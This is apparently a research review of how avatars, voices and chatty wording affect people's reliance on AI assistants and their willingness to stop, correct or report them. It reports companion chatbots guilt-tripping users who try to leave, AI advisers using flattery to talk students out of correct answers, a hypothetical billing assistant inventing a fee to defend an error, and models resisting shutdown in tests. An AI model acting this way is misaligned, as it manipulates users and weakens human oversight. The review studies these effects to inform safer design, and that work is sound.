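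A rough calculation shows how much could get lost between rating and behaviour. The gap between Barrow and Moore's round-eyed and narrow-eyed robots was about half a standard deviation. Suppose that a more appealing avatar raises trust by the same amount, and that trust and reliance correlate at 0.425, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. If the whole correlation reflects an effect of trust on behaviour, reliance would rise by

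0.5 × 0.425 ≈ 0.21 standard deviations

An experiment would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Most of the robot experiments had fewer than 50.

This calculation covers only how a face influences people through trust. Pity, the most common reason people gave for leaving a pleading Nao switched on, doesn't depend on trust. A realistic face that looks frightened might arouse pity even if people rate it less trustworthy than a plain one.

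## Do voices and avatars make people rely more on AI assistants?

A speaking avatar can sway people more than a text chatbot, at least when its advice is sound. It is much less clear whether a voice or a face leads people to accept more wrong answers, because the experiments that deliberately included wrong answers mostly used text. These experiments suggest that the way an assistant writes can make its mistakes more persuasive, even without a face.

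### Adding a speaking avatar

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared four speaking avatars with a text chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 576 people in the US to talk with one of these five AI systems about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes, or to have no conversation. The avatars were an unnamed woman, a beluga whale, and imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Before and after the conversation, everyone chose between two versions of each of four products (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). The two versions cost the same, but one had less packaging.

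The avatar of an unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because both played ordinary characters and had the same facts and similar instructions. People who spoke to this avatar chose on average 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra product for every two or three people. The chatbot did no better than having no conversation.

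People in the avatar group saw a picture, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies aloud, while those in the chatbot group read and typed. Any of these three differences could explain the result. For example, saying aloud that you will buy refills may feel like more of a commitment than typing it, with or without a face on the screen. The researchers used a still, stylised picture to avoid the uncanny valley, so the experiment provides little evidence about realistic faces that move.

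The chatbot's wording may also have differed from the avatar's. The researchers' software labelled 84% of the chatbot's passages as encouraging reflection, compared with 72% of the avatar's, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

The four avatars did not differ significantly in how much they swayed people, so there is no sign that a human figure was more persuasive than a whale. This fits the robot experiments in which a more human-like body made little difference to behaviour. But the whale had its own script, in which it described what was happening to its home, and this may have offset any disadvantage of its appearance.

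People trusted the avatar and the chatbot about equally. They rated the unnamed woman's trustworthiness at 4.62 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 4.57, and their expertise ratings were just as close. The avatar therefore seems to have changed what people chose without making them trust it more.

Participants neither paid for the products nor received them, so their choices had no consequences. After five minutes of talk about packaging, they could also guess which option the researchers hoped they would pick, and a spoken conversation may have made them more willing to pick it. When the researchers asked how much of a bonus people would give to a climate cause, the avatars made no significant difference. When 287 people returned about two months later, only the whale group was significantly ahead of those who had had no conversation, and the group with the unnamed woman no longer was.

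The avatar's advice was reasonable, so following it was not overreliance. A more influential avatar would do more harm when it was wrong, if people didn't notice the error. The experiment didn't test whether they would notice, because the avatar's advice contained no planted errors.

Other experiments have found less of an advantage for avatars. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite one in which an embodied adviser seemed more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. In another, *Future You*, people talked to an AI version of their future selves, and the effects were similar whether it used text, voice or an avatar.

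Researchers can isolate the effect of a face by comparing a voice alone with a voice and a face. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with ten psychology practitioners in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*. Each practitioner played a distressed first-year student in four conversations of five to seven minutes, two with a voice alone and two with a virtual human. Their trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human. The voice also scored higher, by a wider margin, on how well the conversation dealt with the student's problem (8.15 against 7.2).

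These are only averages, without a test of statistical significance. If the 20 trust ratings on each side were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.76²/20 + 1.50²/20) ≈ 0.52

which is larger than the difference itself (0.45). The ratings aren't truly independent, because each person gave four, but the calculation shows how little weight the gap can bear. In one of the two comparisons, the voice was ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and the virtual human came from another company, Soul Machines, so more than the face may have changed.

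The interviews help explain why a face might not raise trust. One practitioner liked having "a friendly face that makes it easier to talk", but another was distressed when the face showed negative expressions. Several felt less pressure with the voice alone, and one said it let them imagine someone they trusted. This pressure could weaken or strengthen oversight, because a user who feels watched may be slower to contradict the assistant or quicker to end the call.

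### Voice compared with text

Much of the evidence on voice comes from surveys of people who already use AI assistants. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports a survey of 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk once the researchers accounted for enjoyment.

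The wish to stop using an assistant is about the closest any of these studies comes to measuring shutdown. If a pleasant voice weakens that wish, people may keep using a device they should unplug. But the survey can't show that the voice had this effect, because the researchers didn't choose which voice each person heard.

A simple example shows how the same pattern could arise without any effect of the voice. Suppose that half of all users love gadgets. Of these, 80% call their assistant's voice human-like and 80% consider the assistant safe, but the two opinions have nothing to do with each other. Among the other users, both figures are 20%. Then 80% of the people who call the voice human-like are gadget lovers, and the share of them who consider the assistant safe is

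0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Among people who don't call the voice human-like, it is 32%. The survey would show a gap of 36 percentage points even though changing the voice wouldn't make anyone feel safer.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who already feel safe with an assistant may relax, enjoy it more and come to hear its voice as more human. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether the answers fit a proposed chain of causes, but a chain in a different order can often fit them equally well. A survey of current users also leaves out anyone who found the assistant too risky to keep.

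Even if the voice did make people feel safer, they wouldn't necessarily be wrong. The survey measured how risky people thought their assistants were but didn't compare that with the actual risk. And because security is separate from accuracy, someone who has stopped worrying about eavesdropping may still double-check a medical answer.

Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, found no such advantage for voice. They surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. People who saw the AI as more of a social actor than a tool tended to find it more credible, partly because they enjoyed it more and thought it more intelligent. Whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI had no similar link to its credibility through enjoyment or perceived intelligence.

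Repeated surveys allow a better test than a single survey because researchers can compare each person's answers with that person's usual answers. If enjoyment makes an AI seem more credible, someone who enjoys it more than usual in one survey should find it more credible in a later one. Klein and Utz looked for such chains of effects over time and found no support for them. This gives reason to doubt the Kansas survey's explanation that enjoyment links a human-like voice to a sense of safety, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

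This was a survey, so it can't rule out an effect of voice. People choose whether to type or speak, and they may speak to an assistant mainly for simple jobs such as setting a timer, where credibility hardly matters. The researchers also didn't compare pleasant voices with flat ones. A cheerful voice might raise credibility while a mechanical one lowers it, and an average over all voice users would hide both effects.

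### Warm and chatty wording

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a friendly tone in a text-only assistant makes people accept more wrong answers when they can easily check them. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions and earned £0.10 per answer. A chatbot gave them its answer to every question, and three of the six were wrong. For example, it might name the Anopheles mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress as the single man-eating animal that had killed the most people.

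Half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm version that gave the same answers, rewritten with emojis and emotional words. It opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Everyone could open a web search with a button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.03). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (approximate 95% interval: 1.1 to 3.9 times). If someone had a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, this increase would raise that chance to about 58%.

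Warmth had no significant effect on whether people looked anything up, and it did not significantly reduce how often they answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.35). Each question had four options, so agreement with the chatbot could rise without accuracy falling if people switched to its wrong answer from another wrong one. However, the estimated effect on accuracy was negative, and the study was too small to rule out a real loss.

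Warmth may make people agree more with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. This explanation fits Yazan and colleagues' results as well as their own, that warmth causes overreliance. Warmth raised agreement with correct answers almost as much as with wrong ones (estimates of 0.66 and 0.72). Only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the estimates are too close to conclude that warmth affects agreement only with wrong answers. If warmth does increase agreement in general, it could raise overall accuracy with a chatbot that is nearly always right, while people caught fewer of its errors.

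The study might understate the effect for two reasons. People rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one), so the contrast was mild. The researchers also excluded anyone who chose the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes, because they assumed these people weren't making an effort. Some of those people may have been the most overreliant participants.

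Whether people checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment with more dangerous errors. For their paper *Chat, but verify*, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant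 was more conversational.

Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person who asked. The researchers also found that a chattier assistant weakened people's assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement, which would be a form of anthropomorphism without a face or voice.

Everyone in the experiment received false information, so it can't show whether a chatty style would also make true information more credible, as it seemed to in the study by Yazan and colleagues. It also measured how credible people found the claim, not whether they would act on it. Someone might rate the ginger claim a point higher and still go to their chemotherapy appointment. When people could check the information, nearly half did, and those who did were less likely to accept false claims.

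Earlier studies found similar effects. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting its inaccuracies, when it was presented as conversation rather than static text. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was worse. But the evidence is mixed, as a third study found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

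Jones and colleagues measured how conversation changes the influence of wrong advice. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions. For each student, the researchers picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had an AI assistant argue for the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with the assistant by text message for up to five minutes. Others saw only one line that named the wrong answer as correct.

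After a conversation, 42% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% after the one-line hint, a difference of 25 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 17 to 33). These students had been 95% confident on average, so the assistant changed the minds of even students who were nearly sure.

A conversation also supplies arguments, even if bad ones, and the hint did not, so we can't tell from the difference how much of the assistant's influence came from its manner and how much from its arguments. In the researchers' analysis of transcripts from all their experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. That suggests manner matters, but advisers may also have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

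### Rating an assistant highly and doing what it suggests

Most of the voice and avatar studies measured trust or credibility, but two sets of experiments from November 2026 show that such ratings can be a misleading guide to behaviour.

In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people decided how to split a real £97 prize, which they might win in a lottery, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT, some discussed it by text with another participant, and others made it without a discussion. The researchers told people truthfully which kind of adviser they had. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

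People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92, a large difference) and its advice as more convincing. But their donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. A moderate effect remains possible, because the data are consistent with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

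The donations don't show whether trust affects behaviour, because when the AI and human advisers suggested an amount, they recommended almost the same one, about £36 on average. People who followed the advice exactly would have donated similar sums in both groups, however much they trusted their adviser. To test whether the more trusted adviser had more influence, the researchers would have needed the two to recommend different amounts.

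The AI also affirmed people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how much to give, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 trials, but in conversation it adjusted to the person it was advising. Someone who hears mostly agreement has little reason to change their decision, and may like the adviser more for agreeing.

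Jones and colleagues found that students' ratings of an assistant didn't match their behaviour in a task with right answers. In their second experiment, students never learned whether the assistant had been correct. Those whose assistant had argued for four wrong answers in a row suspected more errors, rating how often it had been wrong at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among students whose assistant had always been right. But on the next question, which each student had felt unsure about, 89% of the first group and 90% of the second adopted the assistant's answer.

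The students' doubts may have been too weak to act on, or may have formed only when they filled in the questionnaire at the end. Either way, a designer who saw only the ratings would think that people were adjusting to the assistant's mistakes. In the first experiment, where students learned the correct answer after each question, they followed the assistant less once it had proved unreliable.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, again by text. Participants didn't know in advance which kind they had. On the last question, when an adviser argued against a correct answer, the AI persuaded people 63% of the time and human advisers 33%. In this experiment, people's attitudes matched their behaviour, as they also rated the AI as more reliable and more likeable.

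Seeming human doesn't explain the AI's advantage. Afterwards, 94% of the people who had talked to the AI correctly identified it as one. About half of those with a human adviser thought they had talked to an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the rest. The AI's messages were typically about four times as long as the human advisers', and it was probably better at the physics and probability questions. An assistant can evidently persuade people to abandon correct answers without a face, a voice or any pretence of being a person.

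### A realistic face with real errors

The table lists what each study changed or compared, and whether the assistant made mistakes that people could have caught.

| Study | Cue changed or compared | Outcome measured | Size and direction | Errors present? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Text chatbot or speaking avatar with a still picture | Low-packaging products chosen, out of four | 0.40 more with the avatar | None planted |
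| Wen and colleagues | Voice alone or voice with a virtual human | Trust, out of 10 | 0.45 lower with the virtual human; may be chance | None observed |
| University of Kansas | Users' own ratings of human-likeness (survey) | Perceived security risk | Lower, by way of enjoyment | Not studied |
| Klein and Utz | Mainly text or mainly voice use (survey) | Credibility | Text or voice use did not explain it | Not studied |
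| Yazan and colleagues | Neutral or warm wording | Agreement with wrong answers | Odds about doubled with warmth | Yes, half of the answers |
| McVerry | Less or more conversational wording | Credibility of false health claims | Higher with chatty wording | Yes, all of the answers |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | One-line hint or text conversation | Giving up a correct answer | 17% with the hint, 42% with conversation | Yes |
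| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | Human or AI adviser, both by text | Giving up a correct answer | 33% with a human, 63% with the AI | Yes |
| Maier and colleagues | Human or AI adviser, both by text | Donation from a £97 prize | £2.50 less with the AI; may be chance | No right answer |

No row in the table describes an experiment that used a realistic moving face, included real errors and counted how often people corrected them. The four rows with errors all come from experiments that used text, and the two experiments with an avatar or virtual human had no planted errors.

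The experiments by de Visser and colleagues come closest to testing whether people keep relying on a realistic avatar when its advice gets worse, but they used avatars from 2016, which look much less realistic than today's. Tavus has a realistic avatar, but people had nothing to check in its test calls.

Researchers could fill the gap with an experiment in which text, voice and realistic-avatar versions of one assistant follow the same script, with the same planted mistakes. If people caught 50% of the errors in text and 40% with the avatar, and each person encountered only one error, the experiment would need about 385 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the voice and avatar versions would show whether the face has an effect beyond that of the voice.

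## How far do the robot findings apply to AI assistants?

Robot findings that depend on what the machine says are the most likely to carry over to AI assistants, while those that depend on a body in the room mostly won't. A chatbot's plea keeps people in a conversation a little longer, much as a Nao robot's plea makes people slower to switch it off. People have also become so attached to a chatbot without a face that they protested when its maker withdrew it. There is far less evidence on whether a voice or a face changes how people correct or report an assistant.

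### Closing a chat and retiring a model

When someone switches off a Nao robot, it stops moving in front of them. Closing a chat has no such visible effect, and the model goes on answering other people. If people hesitate to switch off a robot because that looks like hurting it, they should hesitate less to close a chat.

But closing a chat is also a weaker form of oversight, because it protects only one user from one conversation. Only the company that runs a model can retire it. A user who thinks the model is dangerous has to report it, and a user who is attached to it can't save it by refusing to shut it down. Users who don't want an assistant shut down may therefore put public pressure on the company. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, though Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this evidence is still limited.

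### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, come closest to reproducing a robot's plea. Most of them earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. A language model posed as a user, exchanged four rounds of messages with each chatbot and then said it was leaving. The study collected 200 replies per app.

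In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something still to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, used none, so the rate across all 1,200 replies was about 31%. The audit can't show whether the companies intended their apps to use these tactics.

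De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults chat by text with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving |
| --- | --- |
| Wished the person a calm day | 15.9 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 seconds |
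| Complained that the person was leaving already | 43.1 seconds |
| Demanded an answer first | 55.1 seconds |
| Pretended to grab the person's arm | 63.3 seconds |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 97.8 seconds |

The plea kept people about 26 seconds longer than the friendly goodbye (approximate 95% interval 12 to 39 seconds). It was the reply most like the Nao robot's, and it had the smallest effect of the five. The hint had the largest effect, apparently because it made people curious.

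The researchers found no sign that guilt explained why anyone stayed, whereas volunteers who left the Nao on most often said they felt sorry for it. The difference may be due to the Nao's body, or to its words, since the Nao said it was afraid and Jessie said it needed company.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after Jessie's appeal. People repeated that they were leaving in about three quarters of them and answered politely in 43%, so some of the extra time was spent trying to leave without being rude, as the media equation would predict. Not everyone was polite, and one person told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

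A half-minute delay is not the same as a refusal, and nobody had asked these people to stop a faulty system. The ten-minute limit also meant that nobody could stay indefinitely. Real users can leave without saying goodbye, which the volunteers facing a Nao could not easily do. In conversation records, only 12% of conversations with Flourish and 23% with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, included a goodbye, so most users would not have given a chatbot a cue to plead.

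Pleading can also backfire. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 out of 100 after the plea, 46 after a neutral reply, and 43 after the hint, which had kept people longest. If real users react as these readers did, the most effective reply for keeping people does little to put them off the app.

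### Months instead of minutes

Most of the robot experiments lasted less than an hour, while people may use the same assistant every day for a year. Familiarity could make a plea less surprising, or it could turn mild sympathy into attachment. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, but both chats were too short to settle the question. Better evidence comes from people who have lived or worked with robots.

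For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the remote-controlled robots they used on missions. The robots didn't look like people or animals, but many of the personnel had named theirs. One operator called his Elly and coaxed it through difficult jobs with "C'mon honey". Another described anger, melancholy and relief when a bomb destroyed a robot that might have saved his life.

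Yet the operators reported that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. Elly's operator said that losing a robot was much better than losing a person. His regret would be mainly practical, because each robot had its quirks and he would have to learn a new one.

Carpenter is less confident that attachment is harmless, and told University of Washington Magazine that it "will affect your decision-making". The interviews don't show that it did, but a soldier may not notice hesitating for a moment, and has good reason not to admit risking a colleague for a machine. The operators also faced an unusually stark choice, because keeping the robot safe could mean sending a person to the bomb. Someone deciding whether to stop using a chatbot rarely has such a strong reason to put attachment aside.

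Owners of home robots have less reason to hide their feelings. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed 13 of them in and around Tokyo for *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*. Some feared the day the manufacturer would stop supporting their robot, and one compared it to losing a pet. After Sony ended support for its original AIBO robot dog, some owners held Buddhist funerals for their robots.

One couple were attached to their robot dog but still willing to switch it off and correct its behaviour. The wife worried about what would happen to the dog after her death, then laughed and said she turned it on and off "all the time at my convenience". They had inherited the dog from the husband's mother, and they erased its memory because it kept mistaking him for her and searching for her.

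Evidence from only one household suggests that attached people may object to permanent loss much more than to an ordinary shutdown. This could help explain the results of the switch-off experiments, in which the Nao hinted that it might never wake up and the iCat was about to lose its memory. Users have little reason to grieve when an assistant is shut down and returns unchanged the next morning.

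The company often decides when a home robot will stop working, as it does with AI models. Moxie, a companion robot for children, stopped working when its maker closed the service. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su argue that companies carefully plan how relationships with such robots begin but neglect how they end. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 72 Americans for *I don’t Want You to Die* and found that respondents held the company and parents, among others, jointly responsible for the children's distress.

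### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend or source of comfort, and 13% said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how ordinary users felt.

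Many people also objected to having no choice. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. The posts with such words were no more likely than the others to express grief. Some users may therefore have been defending their freedom to choose a product more than the model itself.

The words people use to mourn a machine are also an uncertain guide to what they believe about it. According to Kamino and colleagues, people on Twitter mourned robots, including a Mars rover, in much the same terms as they would living things. Someone who accuses OpenAI of killing GPT-4o may not think it was alive.

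OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal on 29 January, saying it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. Its reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people on free accounts, who could no longer select the model, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could.

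Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement on 13 February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could count under two reasons.)

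This time OpenAI did not give way, although developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. Some users had already begun building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Eight months later, campaigners were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it could keep running outside the company (量子位, 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*). In November 2026, users were mourning another model, GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

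The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. Whether that was a failure of oversight depends on why OpenAI wanted to retire the model. The company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. But it said it was finally retiring GPT-4o because of low use and better replacements. If it had been removing a model that was harming people, the same protests could have delayed a safety measure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern for this reason.

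The people who decide whether to shut down an AI may not share its users' attachment. Wu notes that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Governments can also end AI services against users' wishes. In July 2026, a Chinese policy banned AI services that lead to emotional dependence, and Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes users who felt an "emotional void" afterwards.

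The protests over GPT-4o, which had no face, show that people can become attached to an AI system and oppose its shutdown without one. Its voice may have mattered to some of them, since people could talk to it aloud and the posts don't show who did. A face could still strengthen the attachment, but nobody has compared the same assistant with and without one over several months.

### Assistants that answer objections

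Most of the robots followed short scripts, whereas an assistant can respond to the particular reason someone gives for stopping or correcting it.

An assistant's ability to hold a conversation probably makes its mistakes harder to correct. In the text experiments by Jones and colleagues, students abandoned correct answers far more often after a conversation with an assistant than after a one-line hint. The AI was also more persuasive than human advisers, whereas people obeyed robots no more often than they obeyed humans. Persuading someone about a puzzle is different from ordering them to continue a dull task, but a capable assistant may well have more influence than the studies of scripted robots suggest.

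Deferring to an AI assistant is more reasonable when the assistant is competent, because it is usually right. A competent assistant can also help with oversight by admitting a mistake when a user points one out. But a user who rarely sees errors gets less practice at finding them.

Fluent language may also affect people somewhat as a face does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this "linguistic pareidolia" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Just as people see faces in clouds, they may see a mind behind coherent sentences, even when they know that a computer wrote them. The term comes from a review of earlier work and doesn't indicate how strong the tendency is.

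### Who is watching, and what they could lose

Laboratory studies may overstate how readily people give in, because their stakes are low and a user whose own money or health is at risk has more reason to check.

High stakes don't always make people more careful, though. Everyone in the main fire alarm experiment followed the robot, and urgency may have left them little time to think. Deciding on a payment that can wait until tomorrow is more like the bomb-disposal teams' planning than the fire alarm, because the person has time to consider what could go wrong.

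Ordinary users may not think of themselves as overseers. Companion-app users might even like some faults, such as excessive flattery. Trained reviewers know their job is to find faults and have somewhere to report them, but they may stop looking closely after approving hundreds of correct outputs in a row.

None of the robot experiments tested professional reviewers of AI systems. The air force cadets who practised with a robot coach had learned to follow instructions, not to question a machine. Carpenter's operators are a more encouraging example, but they were trained to deal with bombs, and their robots gave no advice.

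### One wrong payment in three forms

Suppose an assistant handles a small company's bills. It misreads a £4,800 invoice and proposes to pay £8,400, which a bookkeeper has to approve. The assistant gives the same explanation whether it uses a text log, a voice call or a realistic avatar.

In the text log, the bookkeeper can compare the proposed payment with the invoice. The main danger is approving it without looking. If the bookkeeper questions the amount and the assistant invents a late fee to justify it, the experiments on text conversations suggest that some people will give in. The studies of pleading robots give no reason to expect the bookkeeper to hesitate over rejecting the payment, because the assistant doesn't beg and isn't being shut down. Reporting the mistake should be easy, since the bookkeeper can copy the entry and send it to the supplier, but no study measured how many people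 would do so.

On a voice call, the bookkeeper hears the figure once and has to remember it while finding the invoice. Having to rely on memory is a good reason to expect fewer corrections, whether or not the voice sounds human. The voice studies didn't count missed errors. Politeness might delay an interruption by a few seconds, as it delayed some people leaving Jessie, but this matters only if the payment goes through in that time. The survey linked human-like voices to a sense of security, which isn't enough to predict whether the bookkeeper will report the mistake.

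The avatar adds a face that can look confident or hurt. If it has already proposed several wrong payments, the bookkeeper may keep trusting it longer than they would trust a system without a face, as people did with a human-like adviser whose advice got worse. Neither that finding nor the high trust ratings people give photographs of generated faces is much evidence about a first mistake. If the avatar looks upset when the bookkeeper rejects a payment, the next rejection may be harder, as it was for people who had disappointed the robot that dropped an egg.

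Whether the bookkeeper would report the avatar is the hardest part to predict. The people who kept a sociable robot's secret had to answer in front of it, whereas the bookkeeper can end the call before complaining. But if the bookkeeper mistakes the avatar for a human employee, the supplier may never learn that its software misreads invoices.

The bookkeeper is therefore most likely to catch the error when reading the text log. The evidence doesn't show whether the error would be harder to catch with the voice or with the avatar, or whether either would make the bookkeeper slower to stop the payment after noticing the error.

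### Which robot findings carry over

A finding is more likely to apply to AI assistants if it depends on words and researchers have seen something similar in text chats. It is less likely to if it depends on the robot having a body, or on the person having no easy way to leave.

| Robot finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plea delays people who want to stop a machine | Likely | A chatbot's plea delayed people by about 26 seconds |
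| About three in ten people leave a pleading machine on | Unlikely for closing a chat, uncertain for permanent deletion | Users can leave without a goodbye, and the assistant is there again the next day |
| Attached owners fear losing a machine for good | Likely | Users protested at both withdrawals of GPT-4o |
| People keep following a machine that has just failed | Likely | Students did the same with a text assistant |
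| People obey a machine no more often than a human | Uncertain | AI advisers persuaded people more than humans did, but they argued and did not give orders |
| A more human-like appearance makes little difference | Uncertain | The robots had plastic faces, and nobody has tested a realistic moving face with planted errors |
| A machine in the same room has more influence | Unlikely | Most assistants have no body to put in the room |
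| An apology wins back some trust | Uncertain | An assistant can apologise just as well, but the brick-laying experiment had no group without an apology |
| People object when a machine cheats them | Uncertain | A false statement in a chat may look like a malfunction |
| People keep a sociable machine's secret | Uncertain | Users may know an assistant for longer, but they can report it from somewhere else |

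## Which designs and rules help people to intervene?

In a large experiment, telling people what a chatbot was trying to persuade them of halved its influence. Telling them only that it was an AI made no measurable difference, although EU law now requires that notice. Other measures, such as preventing systems from pleading with users or having reviewers read logs, follow from the experiments on robots and chatbots. But researchers have rarely tested whether these measures make people more likely to stop, correct or report a faulty system.

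### Labels and stated intentions

A label should remind people that the words don't come from a person, so that they check more and feel less need to be polite. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this with 1,500 UK adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each person rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a short text conversation with a chatbot that argued for it.

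The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an instruction to hide its goal.

Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label alone, 97.8% remembered it, but they probably learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

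Among people who saw the instructions as well as the label, support rose by only 6.3 points. The instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, the experiment's closest measure of willingness to report.

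This is good evidence about persuasion, but its implications for correcting mistakes are less clear. The researchers didn't plant errors, so people may have resisted sound arguments as much as weak ones. An assistant that misreads an invoice has no hidden aim to disclose. The closest equivalent would be a warning about the kinds of mistake it tends to make, and the researchers didn't test such a warning.

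The effect could also fade as people get used to these disclosures. And an operator could lie about a chatbot's purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Freire and colleagues describe three further ideas, from the researcher Birch, for reminding people that a chatbot is artificial. A company could explain how the system works before someone first uses it. It could regularly invite users to change the chatbot's personality, which would show them that the personality is a setting. Or the chatbot could break character from time to time. The effects of all three still need testing.

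Explanations, adjustable settings and reminders may not work well. After a week of learning to program Alexa, students rated it as more intelligent and felt closer to it, so explaining how a system works may not make people feel more distant from it. Adjusting settings takes effort, and Andriella and colleagues point out that, with robots, this disadvantages people who lack time, expertise or confidence. Frequent reminders interrupt the conversation, and people may learn to ignore them.

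A warning could instead appear only beside doubtful answers. But as Freire and colleagues note, a language model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show how likely it is to be right, so the warning might be missing from some of the answers that most need it.

### Removing pleas and human-like cues

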